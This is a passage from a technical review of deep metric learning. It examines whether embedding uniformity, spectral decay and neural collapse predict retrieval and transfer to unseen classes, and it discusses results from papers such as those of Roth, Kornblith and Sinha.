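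On the bird and car datasets, networks with a higher density tended to retrieve unseen classes better, though the relation was weaker than for spectral decay. The product dataset showed no clear relation, probably because five images per class are too few to estimate a class's centre and width well. Neither the distance within classes nor the distance between centres was consistently related to Recall@1 across the three datasets, even though many losses are explicitly designed to produce wide gaps between classes.

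A higher density can help only up to a point. If a network placed all the training birds at random, the centres of its classes would lie close together and the density would be about 7.7, but retrieval would be no better than guessing. The correlation therefore applies to networks that already separate their training classes well. Within that group, the networks whose same-class pairs were farther apart did better, which conflicts with one half of the original claim.

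### Training against compression

To test whether compression causes poor retrieval, Roth and colleagues randomly replaced the negative in a ranking loss, in a small share of cases, with another member of the anchor's class. The loss then pushes two images of the same class apart, which forces the network to represent differences that the labels ignore. This lowered spectral decay and changed Recall@1 as follows.

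| Loss | CUB200-2011 | CARS196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise contrastive | 61.5 → 63.6 | 75.8 → 81.1 | 73.2 → 74.4 |
| Margin, starting boundary 0.6 | 62.5 → 64.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 77.4 → 77.6 |
| Margin, starting boundary 1.2 | 63.1 → 63.3 | 79.9 → 81.1 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 62.9 → 63.0 | 78.7 → 80.4 | 77.6 → 77.7 |
| Triplet | 62.9 → 63.3 | 79.1 → 81.2 | 77.4 → 77.3 |

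The gains are substantial on the cars, mixed on the birds and close to zero on the products, except with the pairwise contrastive loss. That loss, an older relative of the contrastive loss used in self-supervised learning, pulls members of a class together without limit, whereas the triplet loss stops once the margin is satisfied. Roth and colleagues argue that it therefore compresses classes most and benefits most from the change.

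They also tried the opposite, using Manifold Mixup, a technique that blends the internal features of training images and is known to compress representations. It lowered Recall@1 on the birds with all three losses they tried. (The paper describes the compressed networks as having lower spectral decay scores, which contradicts its own definition and is presumably a slip.)

These experiments make it more likely that compression is harmful, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of directions. Pushing members of a class apart also makes the classes less compact, so either change could explain the gains. The swapped examples also act as a kind of label noise, which can reduce overfitting in other ways.

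### Two meanings of uniformity

Later papers often cite Roth and colleagues as evidence that uniform embeddings generalise better. Their strong result is for spectral decay, which measures how evenly the embeddings use the available directions, not how evenly they cover the sphere. A correlation with spectral decay doesn't imply one with L_uniform, because singular values can fail to reveal clumps and L_uniform can fail to reveal lost dimensions.

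The two ideas became mixed in the literature within a year. In their 2021 follow-up, Roth and colleagues trained a small embedding to reproduce the similarities between images in several larger ones. With one of the losses, this raised Recall@1 from 63.1% to 67.2% on the birds and from 79.9% to 86.5% on the cars. The method also lowered spectral decay and raised density. In their reply to reviewers, they described these changes as higher feature diversity and "embedding space uniformity", and cited Wang and Isola alongside the 2020 study, although they did not measure coverage in the comparison.

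In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) note more explicitly that notions of uniformity differ. They describe the measure based on distances between pairs and the one based on singular values, and use the latter. One of their reasons is that comparing all pairs in a large dataset takes a lot of computation. This is a weak objection, because L_uniform is an average and a random sample of pairs would estimate it well. Even the full bird training set has only about 17 million pairs. Their experiments with artificially unbalanced bird and car data put images of every class in both the training and the test set, so those results don't concern unseen classes.

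*LatentDR* (2023) computes L_uniform and same-class alignment, and describes uniformity as a sign of a method's ability to generalise. But it studies generalisation to new domains, such as from photographs to drawings, not to new classes.

Embeddings can have low spectral decay, meaning that they use more directions, without being spread evenly on the sphere. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Transfer with Label Relaxation for Improved Metric Learning*, trained a second network on the similarities that a first network assigned to pairs of images, instead of same-class or different-class labels. Recall@1 on the cars rose from 86.4% to 89.6%, and spectral decay fell. Their best version didn't scale its embeddings to length one, so they weren't on a sphere. It had lower spectral decay than the scaled version and better retrieval, by 1.4 points on the cars and 1.7 on the birds.

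### Harder splits

The standard benchmarks hold out a more or less arbitrary half of the classes. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Roth and colleagues measured how different the two halves are using a Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of images in the feature space of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The distance for the standard split is 52.6 for the birds, 8.6 for the cars and 3.4 for the products. A random split of the car images, with the same classes on both sides, gives 2.3. So the unseen cars in the standard test belong to new classes, but as a group they look much like the training cars.

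The researchers built harder splits in three steps:

1. Find the training classes whose average features lie far from the rest of the training set and close to the test set, and the test classes for which the reverse holds.
2. Swap them, two classes at a time for the birds and cars and 1,000 at a time for the products, until swapping no longer increases the distance.
3. Remove the classes in each half that most resemble the other half, while keeping at least 50% of the data.

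With the birds, they also ran the swaps in reverse to create easier splits. This gave nine splits of the birds, with distances from 19 to 174, and eight each of the cars and products, with distances up to 123 and 235 respectively. Repeating the procedure with features from other pretrained networks gave similar increases in difficulty.

They then compared eight methods, including UniformPrior, which Sinha and colleagues designed to spread embeddings evenly. The table shows Recall@1 for five of them, averaged over the range of difficulty.

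| Method | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 63.6 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Margin loss with swapped negatives | 65.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| UniformPrior | 65.7 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| DiVA, which adds self-supervised training | 66.4 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| Self-distillation from larger embeddings | 67.7 | 80.2 | 75.1 |

Every method got worse as the split became harder. From the easiest bird split to the hardest, UniformPrior fell from 76.5% to 60.8%, and the multi-similarity loss, a ranking loss, fell from 76.4% to 58.2%, so UniformPrior's lead grew from 0.1 points to 2.6. This suggests that spreading embeddings helps more when the new classes are less familiar. But on the products, UniformPrior had no advantage over the plain margin loss. The two methods at the bottom of the table, which do not aim directly at an even spread, did better on all three datasets.

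Milbich and colleagues also checked whether the four measures from the 2020 study still correlated with retrieval performance. Since Recall@1 falls on harder splits regardless of method, they rescaled both the measures and the scores to 0–1 within each split. This shows whether a measure distinguishes the better networks for a given set of unseen classes, as a practical predictor must. None of the four did so consistently across splits and datasets. Restricting the comparison to basic losses like those in the 2020 study, or using a different retrieval score, didn't change the conclusion.

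This is the strongest evidence against using spectral decay as a general predictor, but it is limited. The comparison covers only eight methods, and rescaling makes each split's result sensitive to its best and worst networks. The embeddings also had 512 dimensions instead of 128, which alone could alter the relation. The study reports trend lines without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how far the relation weakened. L_uniform wasn't among the four measures, so its relation to retrieval on these splits is unknown.

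Even the hardest splits in these benchmarks stay within one kind of object, such as new species of bird or new models of car, so their results may be weak evidence about transfer to a different domain. When Milbich and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as from birds to cars, the result was rarely better than ordinary ImageNet training.

### Crowding around the training classes

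All the correlations above use measurements on training embeddings, on the assumption that unseen classes will spread out similarly. An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *Deep Randomized Ensembles for Metric Learning*, Xuan, Souvenir and Pless (2018) trained a network with a 96-dimensional embedding on 96 car classes, then found the training image with the most similar embedding for each image in the 98 test classes. For most test images, the cosine was above 0.9. If all the images were random points on the sphere, the closest of nearly 8,000 training images would typically have a cosine a little under 0.4.

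The unseen car classes were therefore embedded very close to the training classes, which L_uniform on the training data wouldn't reveal. Retrieval can still work if the unseen classes are close to different training classes. But with about as many unseen classes as training classes, some will probably be close to the same one, and then only the variation within that region can distinguish them. This may be why more variation within training classes was associated with better retrieval on the birds and cars.

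Xuan and colleagues reduced the crowding by changing the labels. They randomly merged the 96 classes into 24 groups of four and trained a network to recognise the groups. This moved the test images further from the training images, and joining the embeddings of 4 or 24 such networks, each with a different grouping, moved them further still. Recall@1 on the cars rose steeply as they added the first few networks, then levelled off.

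The extra spread may help explain the better retrieval, as they suggest, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the ordinary benefit of combining networks whose errors differ. Part of the extra distance also follows arithmetically, because the cosine between two joined embeddings is the average of the cosines in the individual networks. A test image therefore has a very close neighbour only if the same training image is close in nearly all of them.

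### Measurements of L_uniform

*Non-isotropy Regularization for Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Vinyals and Akata, 2022) reports measurements on the hypersphere itself. A proxy loss depends only on the angles between an image and the class proxies. Images at the same angle from their own proxy can therefore lie in almost any direction around it, and the loss does little to arrange them meaningfully. The paper adds a second, invertible network trained to convert each embedding, given its proxy, into simple random noise and back. This encourages the main network to give each image its own position relative to the proxy.

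The paper reports the average inside L_uniform without taking its logarithm. With the logarithm added, the results for one loss, Proxy Anchor, are:

| | Birds, before → after | Cars, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 64.4% → 66.0% | 82.4% → 85.2% |
| L_uniform | −2.55 → −2.63 | −2.54 → −2.63 |
| Spectral decay | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.13 |
| Density | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.68 |

Retrieval was better when embeddings were spread more evenly on the sphere. But the paper compares only one loss, with and without one addition, on two datasets, which is too little to estimate a correlation. L_uniform also changed only slightly, while spectral decay fell by a quarter to a third. Because all the measures changed together, the table can't show which of them matters. The paper also labels the density ratio "Representational Uniformity/Density", which adds to the confusion over terms.

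All four L_uniform scores are much worse than −3.57, the score for 100 fully collapsed classes at right angles to each other. Same-class pairs make up only about 1% of all pairs of birds, too few to explain a score as poor as −2.55. Many images of different species must therefore be separated by much less than a right angle. These networks' embeddings are far from the even spread that the theory assumes, yet the networks were among the best of their time at retrieving unseen classes.

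The rise in density means that classes became looser relative to the gaps between them. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) also found, across pretrained image encoders, that embeddings more spread out overall were more spread out within each class. A measure that rewards both an even spread and tight classes would therefore be an ambiguous indicator of the improvement in the table. These figures presumably describe the training images, so they don't measure how tightly the unseen classes cluster.

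Other work supports the value of structure within classes but does not measure the spread of the whole set. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024) represents each image as a probability distribution on the sphere instead of a single point. This raised Recall@1 on the held-out birds and cars, and letting the spread of the class distributions differ by direction raised it further.

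The few-shot method of Trosten and colleagues comes closest to testing uniformity on the unseen classes themselves. It balances uniformity against keeping similar images together, and accuracy rose sharply once they gave uniformity a high weight.

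## Supervised training and classes packed too tightly

The original claim requires embeddings to be spread evenly and positive pairs to be packed closely. When the positive pairs are members of one class, packing them closer probably doesn't always help. On the bird and car benchmarks, networks with looser training classes tended to retrieve unseen classes better. Larger experiments on ImageNet gave a similar result. Networks trained with losses that packed the training classes more tightly did better on those classes but worse on other datasets. According to an opposing theory, tight training classes lead to tight unseen classes. This seems most plausible when there are many training classes and the unseen ones resemble them.

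### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho described what they called neural collapse, which happens when training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, the class centre. The centres, measured from the overall mean, move as far apart as they can, with the same angle between every pair. With K classes, the cosine between any two centres is then −1/(K − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 classes. The network then assigns each image to the nearest centre. The hypothetical bird network, with 100 collapsed species at right angles, has almost exactly this arrangement.

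Full collapse is best understood as a limit, which real networks approach on their training images but not on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks on five small image datasets past the point where they made no training errors. In most cases the spread within each training class shrank to almost nothing, while test images of the same classes stayed much more scattered. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test classes became tighter but the training classes became looser. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets within the usual number of training steps.

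### Why the lost differences matter

Suppose a network is trained to tell dogs from cats, with every dog breed labelled "dog". Early in training, the embeddings of dog photographs might vary with ear shape and coat. These differences don't help to separate dogs from cats, and they keep the embeddings away from the centre of the dog class, so further training tends to remove them until, in the limit, all dog photographs have the same embedding.

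Someone then uses the network to sort poodles, beagles, huskies, pugs and collies. All five breeds have the same embedding, so any classifier fitted to the embeddings gives every photograph the same label and is right 20% of the time. Recall@1 is also about 20%, because every dog is equally close to every other. For an entirely new class, such as foxes, the result depends on which features the network kept. If it kept only those that separate dogs from cats, it might well give foxes and wolves the same embedding.

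In a similar experiment, Hui and colleagues trained one network to separate odd from even handwritten digits and another to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, saving copies of each during training. They then used each copy as the starting point for learning the original digits or objects from other images. The copies with tighter training classes reached lower accuracy, but they had also trained for longer, so the tightness may not be the cause.

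### Nine losses on ImageNet

The most thorough comparison comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses or modifications of the usual loss, softmax cross-entropy. For each network they computed

class separation = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance over all pairs),

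where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. On the unit sphere this is half the squared distance, so the ratio equals same-class L_align divided by the average squared distance between random inputs. A separation of 0.35 means that two members of a class are, on this scale, 65% as far apart as two random images.

They then froze the networks and tested them on eight datasets: dishes (Food-101), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, birds (Birdsnap), scenes (SUN397), cars, pets and flowers. They fitted a linear probe to each dataset and also classified images by their nearest labelled neighbours. All figures except class separation are accuracies in per cent.

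| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Nearest neighbours, mean of eight datasets | Cars, linear probe | Pets, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 64 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 63 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 62 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout before the final layer | 77.5 | 0.46 | 63 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Normalised class scores | 77.8 | 0.52 | 57 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
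| Extra weight penalty on the final layer | 77.7 | 0.57 | 61 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on large class scores | 77.7 | 0.60 | 58 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 53 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

All eight alternatives separated the ImageNet classes more than plain softmax did, and all but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. They did worse on most other datasets. The Spearman correlation between class separation and mean linear-probe accuracy was −0.93. It was still about −0.90 without squared error, which is an outlier on both measures. Using nearest-neighbour results instead of linear probes gives about the same correlation.

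The losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they changed only the temperature of the cosine softmax. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and linear-probe accuracy on the cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. At 0.01, separation was only 0.24 and accuracy on the cars was 62.9%, but ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 74.9%.

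A likely reason is that the loss stops tightening classes earlier at low temperatures. Suppose an image's cosine with its own class is 0.15 higher than with each of the other 999. At a temperature of 0.01, the network already gives the right class a probability of 99.97%, so moving the image closer to its class would barely reduce the loss. At 0.08, the same gap gives a probability below 1%, so training has to tighten the class much further.

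Pets is an exception, since slightly greater separation helped there. Of the 37 breeds in that dataset, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues also fitted a new classifier for the original ImageNet classes to a small set of images, and the more separated embeddings did better. They concluded that such networks overfit to the training *classes* instead of the training images. Tighter classes therefore help when the target classes are the ones the network trained on, so a transfer benchmark that includes training classes can hide the harm to transfer on unseen classes.

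These tests use target labels, so they aren't zero-shot retrieval, though most of the target classes were not in ImageNet. The effect is also limited to frozen embeddings. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each target dataset, the best alternative beat softmax by only 0.2 points on average. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which change a lot during fine-tuning anyway.

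### A newer test with looser classes

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found a similar relation inside a single network. They trained a VGG17, an older image architecture, on ImageNet-100, then trained classifiers for four other datasets on the outputs of different layers. Layers with stronger collapse transferred worse (Pearson correlation −0.60). This is weaker evidence than a comparison between networks, because later layers are more specialised in other ways as well as more collapsed.

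They also built networks that resist collapse. A loss term pushes each embedding on the unit sphere away from its nearest neighbour, and frozen layers added between the encoder and the classifier make the collapse happen there instead of in the encoder. In the table, a higher variability score means the training classes are less tightly packed, and the transfer error is an average over eight datasets.

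| Architecture | Within-class variability, standard → modified | Transfer error, standard → modified |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 → 2.18 | 49.5% → 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 → 1.76 | 49.4% → 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | 2.47 → 5.77 | 52.7% → 52.6% |

The vision transformer's classes became more than twice as loose, with almost no effect on transfer. Even the gain for VGG17 may have little to do with looseness, because the modified version also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other images in the batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone. When batch normalisation was restored, the modified VGG17 had a variability of 1.40 and a transfer error of 52.0%, so its classes were looser than the standard network's but it transferred slightly worse.

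### Class collapse in contrastive training

A sufficiently flexible encoder minimizes the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues by again mapping each class to a single point, which researchers call class collapse. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Balanced* that a collapsed encoder does as badly as possible at separating subclasses as the amount of data grows.

They tried two remedies. One adds a contrastive term whose negatives all come from the anchor's own class, which pushes images of the same class apart. The other appends the embedding of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and so has to keep details that the class labels ignore. To test these remedies, they trained on coarse labels and fitted a linear probe to finer ones. The headings show the number of coarse and fine classes.

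| Training | CIFAR-10 (2 → 10) | CIFAR-100 (20 → 100) | TinyImageNet (67 → 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised contrastive | 77.6% | 60.5% | 44.9% |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Supervised, with classmates pushed apart | 77.1% | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised, with autoencoder | 71.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| Supervised, with both | 79.1% | 65.0% | 49.6% |

Pushing examples of the same class apart raised accuracy by 25 points with two coarse classes but only about 2 or 3 points with more. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to collapse being easier with fewer coarse classes. Even in the worst result, collapse was far from complete. Accuracy on the ten classes was 51.8%, and it couldn't have exceeded 20% if all animals had shared one point and all vehicles another.

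More important for the claim about uniformity, Chen and colleagues argue that spread within classes is not enough. Their modified loss stays the same if the embeddings of two dogs swap places, so it has the random-placement problem within each class: it can be low even when poodles and beagles are scattered at random around the dog centre. Their bound on the error for subclasses depends on the typical distance of an embedding from its subclass centre divided by its typical distance from the class centre. To lower this bound, training has to spread out the dog embeddings while keeping those of each breed close together.

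Augmentations seem to produce much of this effect. Without them, accuracy fell by 35.4 points, even though the loss still pushed examples of the same class apart. The largest value of the ratio was 1.94 under the plain supervised loss and 1.05 with the extra term and augmentations.

Their theory gives little guidance on how much spread to aim for. For two classes, they prove that a partly spread arrangement beats both full collapse and a fully even spread if the weight on the extra term lies between 2/3 and an upper limit. In 128 dimensions at a temperature of 0.1, that limit is only about 0.68. Their CIFAR-10 experiments also showed only a small region of partial spread between collapse and near-uniformity. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) continues this line of work by mixing the supervised loss with the ordinary self-supervised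 one.

The fine classes in these tests are new labels for kinds of images the network has already trained on, so the tests are good evidence about lost detail but only indirect evidence about species or objects absent from the training set.

### When collapse carries over to new classes

In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argue nearly the opposite, that collapse explains why classifiers transfer so well. Their measure divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centres. It resembles Luthra and colleagues' V but includes variance in every direction.

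The argument treats classes the way statisticians usually treat individual images. If a network classifies a large random sample of images well, it will probably do well on further images from the same source. Likewise, if it makes many randomly chosen classes compact, it should make further classes from the same source compact. The gap in compactness between training classes and new ones shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training classes. New classes that are compact and well separated need very few labelled examples.

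The proof assumes that the training and new classes are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the centres of any two classes, including new ones, stay at least a fixed distance apart. The second assumption excludes the main danger, that two new species land on the same point. A year later, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, acknowledged that their earlier assumptions may be hard to justify and proved bounds that don't need them. These bounds are very loose. In the simplest one, with five new classes and five examples of each, the term for collapse is about 870 times the average variance ratio, so the bound is informative only if the ratio is below about 0.001.

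The experiments are more convincing. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes from four datasets, then used a few labelled examples to classify classes absent from training. As training went on, the variance ratio fell for both the training classes and the new ones. With more training classes, the new classes became more compact and few-shot accuracy rose.

However, the training classes became looser when there were more of them, because the task was harder. Across these runs, better transfer therefore went with less collapse on the training data. The number of classes is the likely cause, since a network needs more features to separate 60 classes than to separate 5. The ratio for new classes also stayed relatively high except on handwritten characters, so "collapse" overstates what happened to them.

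The same experiments indicate how much the theory depends on new classes resembling the training classes. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-FS and FC-100, split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into training and new classes. CIFAR-FS splits them at random, while FC-100 keeps related classes together, so its new classes belong to groups absent from training. With five labelled examples per class, accuracy was 81.5% on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC-100. Part of this gap may be because the new classes in FC-100 are also harder to tell apart.

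It is almost certainly good for the new classes to be compact, and Galanti and colleagues found that their compactness correlated strongly with few-shot accuracy. The disagreement is about whether compact *training* classes make the new classes compact. They probably do if the training classes are so varied that separating them takes most of the features the new classes need. This is less likely when the new classes are finer than the training classes, as dog breeds are finer than "dog", or when they differ in other details. Kornblith and colleagues found that even the 1,000 classes of ImageNet weren't enough for car models or dishes.

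Few-shot results are mixed. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which greater class separation improved accuracy on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and another in which a loss that reduced separation improved accuracy. Newer results are also mixed. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports better transfer from losses on the hypersphere that encourage collapse, using classifiers fitted to eight target datasets. This contradicts the rule that tighter classes always transfer worse. However, *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which limiting collapse "to a certain extent" during pretraining improved transfer. Its own training procedure stops early based on the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between them. In eight runs, this beat training to the end by only about 0.4 points on average.

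### Separating the two kinds of spread

A loss can also treat spread between classes and spread within them as separate quantities. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, proposed to maximise

uniformity gap = a × (uniformity of the class centres) − b × (sum of the uniformity within each class),

where a and b are weights. The most successful version represents each class by a learned point on the sphere. It pushes these points apart with a force that grows as they approach each other, and pulls every image towards the point for its class. The minus sign matters here, because this loss rewards an even spread of centres and *penalises* an even spread within classes. Liu and colleagues prove that its optimum is neural collapse, or, when there are too many classes for equal angles, something close to evenly spaced centres.

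With a ResNet-18, the loss lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 24.9% to 23.5% and on CIFAR-10 from 5.45% to 5.03%. Even class points fixed at random positions during training gave an error of 24.2% on CIFAR-100, so learning the positions evidently adds little to ordinary cross-entropy. On a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 45.6%. When the classes of CIFAR-10 arrived one after another and storage was limited to 200 old images, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.7%.

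All of these gains were measured on classes the network trained on, where tight classes also helped in the ImageNet comparison. For unseen classes, the results of Kornblith and colleagues suggest that a smaller b, or even a negative one, might be better.

### Which spread matters

Class centres clearly need some distance between them, but more distance doesn't reliably help. Networks that classify their training data well already have well-separated centres, and Roth and colleagues found no consistent relation between this distance and Recall@1. Within-class spread is more strongly linked to transfer, provided that similar images stay together and the network still separates its classes.

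The evidence that overall spread predicts transfer is weakest, partly because few of these studies measured it. Spread could even be a misleading predictor, judging by one detail in the ImageNet comparison. In the last hidden layer, whose values are never negative, the softmax networks had 93% non-zero values, while the cosine-softmax and squared-error networks had fewer than 25%. Vectors with mostly positive entries tend to point in similar directions, while sparse ones can easily lie at right angles to each other. The two losses that transferred worst may therefore have produced the more even overall spread, although Kornblith and colleagues didn't compute L_uniform.

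As with the 100 collapsed species, tight classes barely affect L_uniform when there are many of them. Under full neural collapse, L_uniform is −0.69 with two classes, −2.75 with 20 and −3.95 with 1,000. An even spread in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 gives −4.00. L_uniform would therefore make it easy to detect a network that had reduced all animals to one point and all vehicles to another. But for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, collapsing each class to its own point and spreading the embeddings perfectly evenly give values only 0.05 apart.

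## Experiments that increase spread on purpose

Networks with more spread-out embeddings may transfer better for some other reason, such as a better loss or longer training, so a correlation across networks can't establish that spread improves transfer. A more direct test is to add a loss term that pushes embeddings apart and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If transfer then improves, the added term caused it, though not necessarily by increasing spread.

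When a regulariser (an extra loss term that favours some solutions over others) increases spread and improves transfer, the spread may not be the cause. The regulariser also changes how close positive pairs lie, how many directions the embeddings use and how long the vectors are before normalisation, and it may make overfitting harder. To credit a gain to spread, researchers need to measure spread with and without the regulariser, and ideally compare the regulariser with one that works differently. Even a clean result would leave open whether L_uniform can rank networks, because more spread might improve every network by two points while other differences between the networks matter far more.

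### A discriminator that rewards spread

The most direct attempt with unseen classes is the UniformPrior method of Sinha and colleagues. They train a small second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the main network's features from random points in a hypercube with coordinates between −1 and 1. They train the main network on its usual loss plus a term that falls when the discriminator classifies the main network's features as points from the cube. They chose this indirect method because the usual measure of distance between distributions has no simple formula for a bounded uniform target.

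In many dimensions, L_uniform is nearly the same for random points from a cube, scaled to length one, as for a perfectly even spread on the sphere. In 128 dimensions, both values are −3.94 to two decimals.

Recall@1 on the held-out birds of CUB200-2011 rose with all three losses:

| Loss | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Margin | 63.1% | 65.0% |
| Multi-similarity | 62.8% | 65.4% |

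Repeated runs had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.7 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The figures without the prior come from Roth and colleagues, whose code Sinha and colleagues reused without tuning the original losses. The gains are large for this benchmark, where the choice of loss alone changes Recall@1 by less than five points. Under larger class shifts, the method kept an advantage on birds but not on product photographs. A standard learning-rate schedule added a further 0.9 points to the multi-similarity result, so a choice unrelated to spread can improve results nearly half as much as the prior did with the margin loss.

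The experiment is good evidence that the added term helps with unseen classes, but weaker evidence that it does so by spreading embeddings more evenly. The discriminator acts on the features just before the network's last layer, whereas retrieval uses that layer's 128-number output. In a standard ResNet-50, those earlier features are never negative, but half of the target's coordinates are. Unless Sinha and colleagues changed the architecture, the features could never match the target, and the discriminator could distinguish the two by the presence of negative values. The results tables also include no measure of spread.

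The few-shot results are similar. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with five classes and five examples of each, the prior lowered the error rate from 1.0% to 0.9% for one method and from 1.5% to 1.3% for another. The error rate for the prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues stayed at 0.4%. These methods had little room to improve, and the gains were generally largest with one example per class.

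A harder test is Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image collections and uses eight for training. Adding the prior to an existing method raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.3% on ImageNet and from 52.2% to 54.6% on MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs not used for training. Both gains are a little over twice the stated margin of error of about one point.

### The dose test on digits

If spread causes better transfer, increasing it should improve transfer further, at least up to a point. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing the cube with Gaussian targets of increasing variance. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and tested it on USPS digits, and also did the reverse.

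| Target for the features | Variance per coordinate | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 43.98% | 27.23% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 43.45% | 26.02% |
| Gaussian | 5 | 56.45% | 37.96% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 59.80% | 43.76% |
| Uniform cube | 0.33 | 67.2% | 56.2% |

The paper concludes that accuracy improves as the target distribution becomes more uniform. However, the two narrowest Gaussian targets gave lower accuracy than no target, and from USPS to MNIST, so did even a Gaussian with a variance of 5. Imposing a distribution therefore doesn't help in itself, which counts against the idea that any regulariser would have worked.

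But these four Gaussians differ only in the typical length of their vectors, not in their spread on the hypersphere. Each has a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, so its directions cover the sphere evenly and L_uniform is the same for all four. Longer features make a classifier's scores more extreme, which could affect training in several ways unrelated to spread.

The cube doesn't fit the series either. Sinha and colleagues reason that a wider Gaussian is more uniform because less of its mass is near the centre. The cube's variance of a third falls between those of the two Gaussians that did worst, yet the cube did best by a wide margin. Some property of the cube seems to have helped, but the test can't show which one.

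The ResNet-18 baseline may also have been unusually poor. LeNet, a much older and smaller network, reached 75.2% from MNIST to USPS with no prior, well above the ResNet-18 with its best prior. The prior raised LeNet's accuracy by only 4.4 points, compared with 18.2 for the ResNet-18. This would make sense if the larger network had badly overfitted the training digits. None of these figures measures transfer to unseen classes, because MNIST and USPS contain the same digit classes.

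### Spreading the test items themselves

Trosten and colleagues intervened after training, on the embeddings of the new classes. Having proved that an exactly even spread has no hubs, they designed a method called noHub, which rearranges the images of one few-shot task on a sphere. It works as follows:

1. Take all the images in the task. With five new classes, one labelled example of each and 15 unlabelled queries per class, there are 80.
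2. Compute the cosine between every two images in the original features and convert these cosines into weights p that add up to 1, with similar images getting larger weights.
3. Give each image a new point z on a sphere in 400 dimensions, starting from the principal components of the features.
4. Move the points in 150 small steps to reduce the loss below, then pass them to an ordinary few-shot classifier.

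loss = −α × κ × [ sum of p × (z·z′) over all pairs ] + (1 − α) × log [ sum of e^(κ z·z′) over all pairs ].

The first term pulls similar images together and the second pushes all images apart. κ is a constant that corresponds to 1/τ in the contrastive loss, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the first term, all 80 images would be equally far from one another.

With ResNet-18 features, average accuracy over six classifiers changed as follows. The baseline is features scaled to length one, because one classifier is sensitive to vector length and does no better than chance on unscaled features.

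| | Scaled features | noHub |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, one example per class | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| Birds, five examples | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| mini-ImageNet, one example | 68.2% | 72.6% |
| mini-ImageNet, five examples | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The gain is about four points with one labelled example and at most one point with five. This fits the hub explanation, because a single labelled image that is a hub attracts queries from every class, and averaging five examples weakens this effect. In the one-example bird tasks, hubs filled 24% of the places in nearest-neighbour lists before noHub and 11% after it. Subtracting the mean before scaling lowered this share only to 20% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 78.3%.

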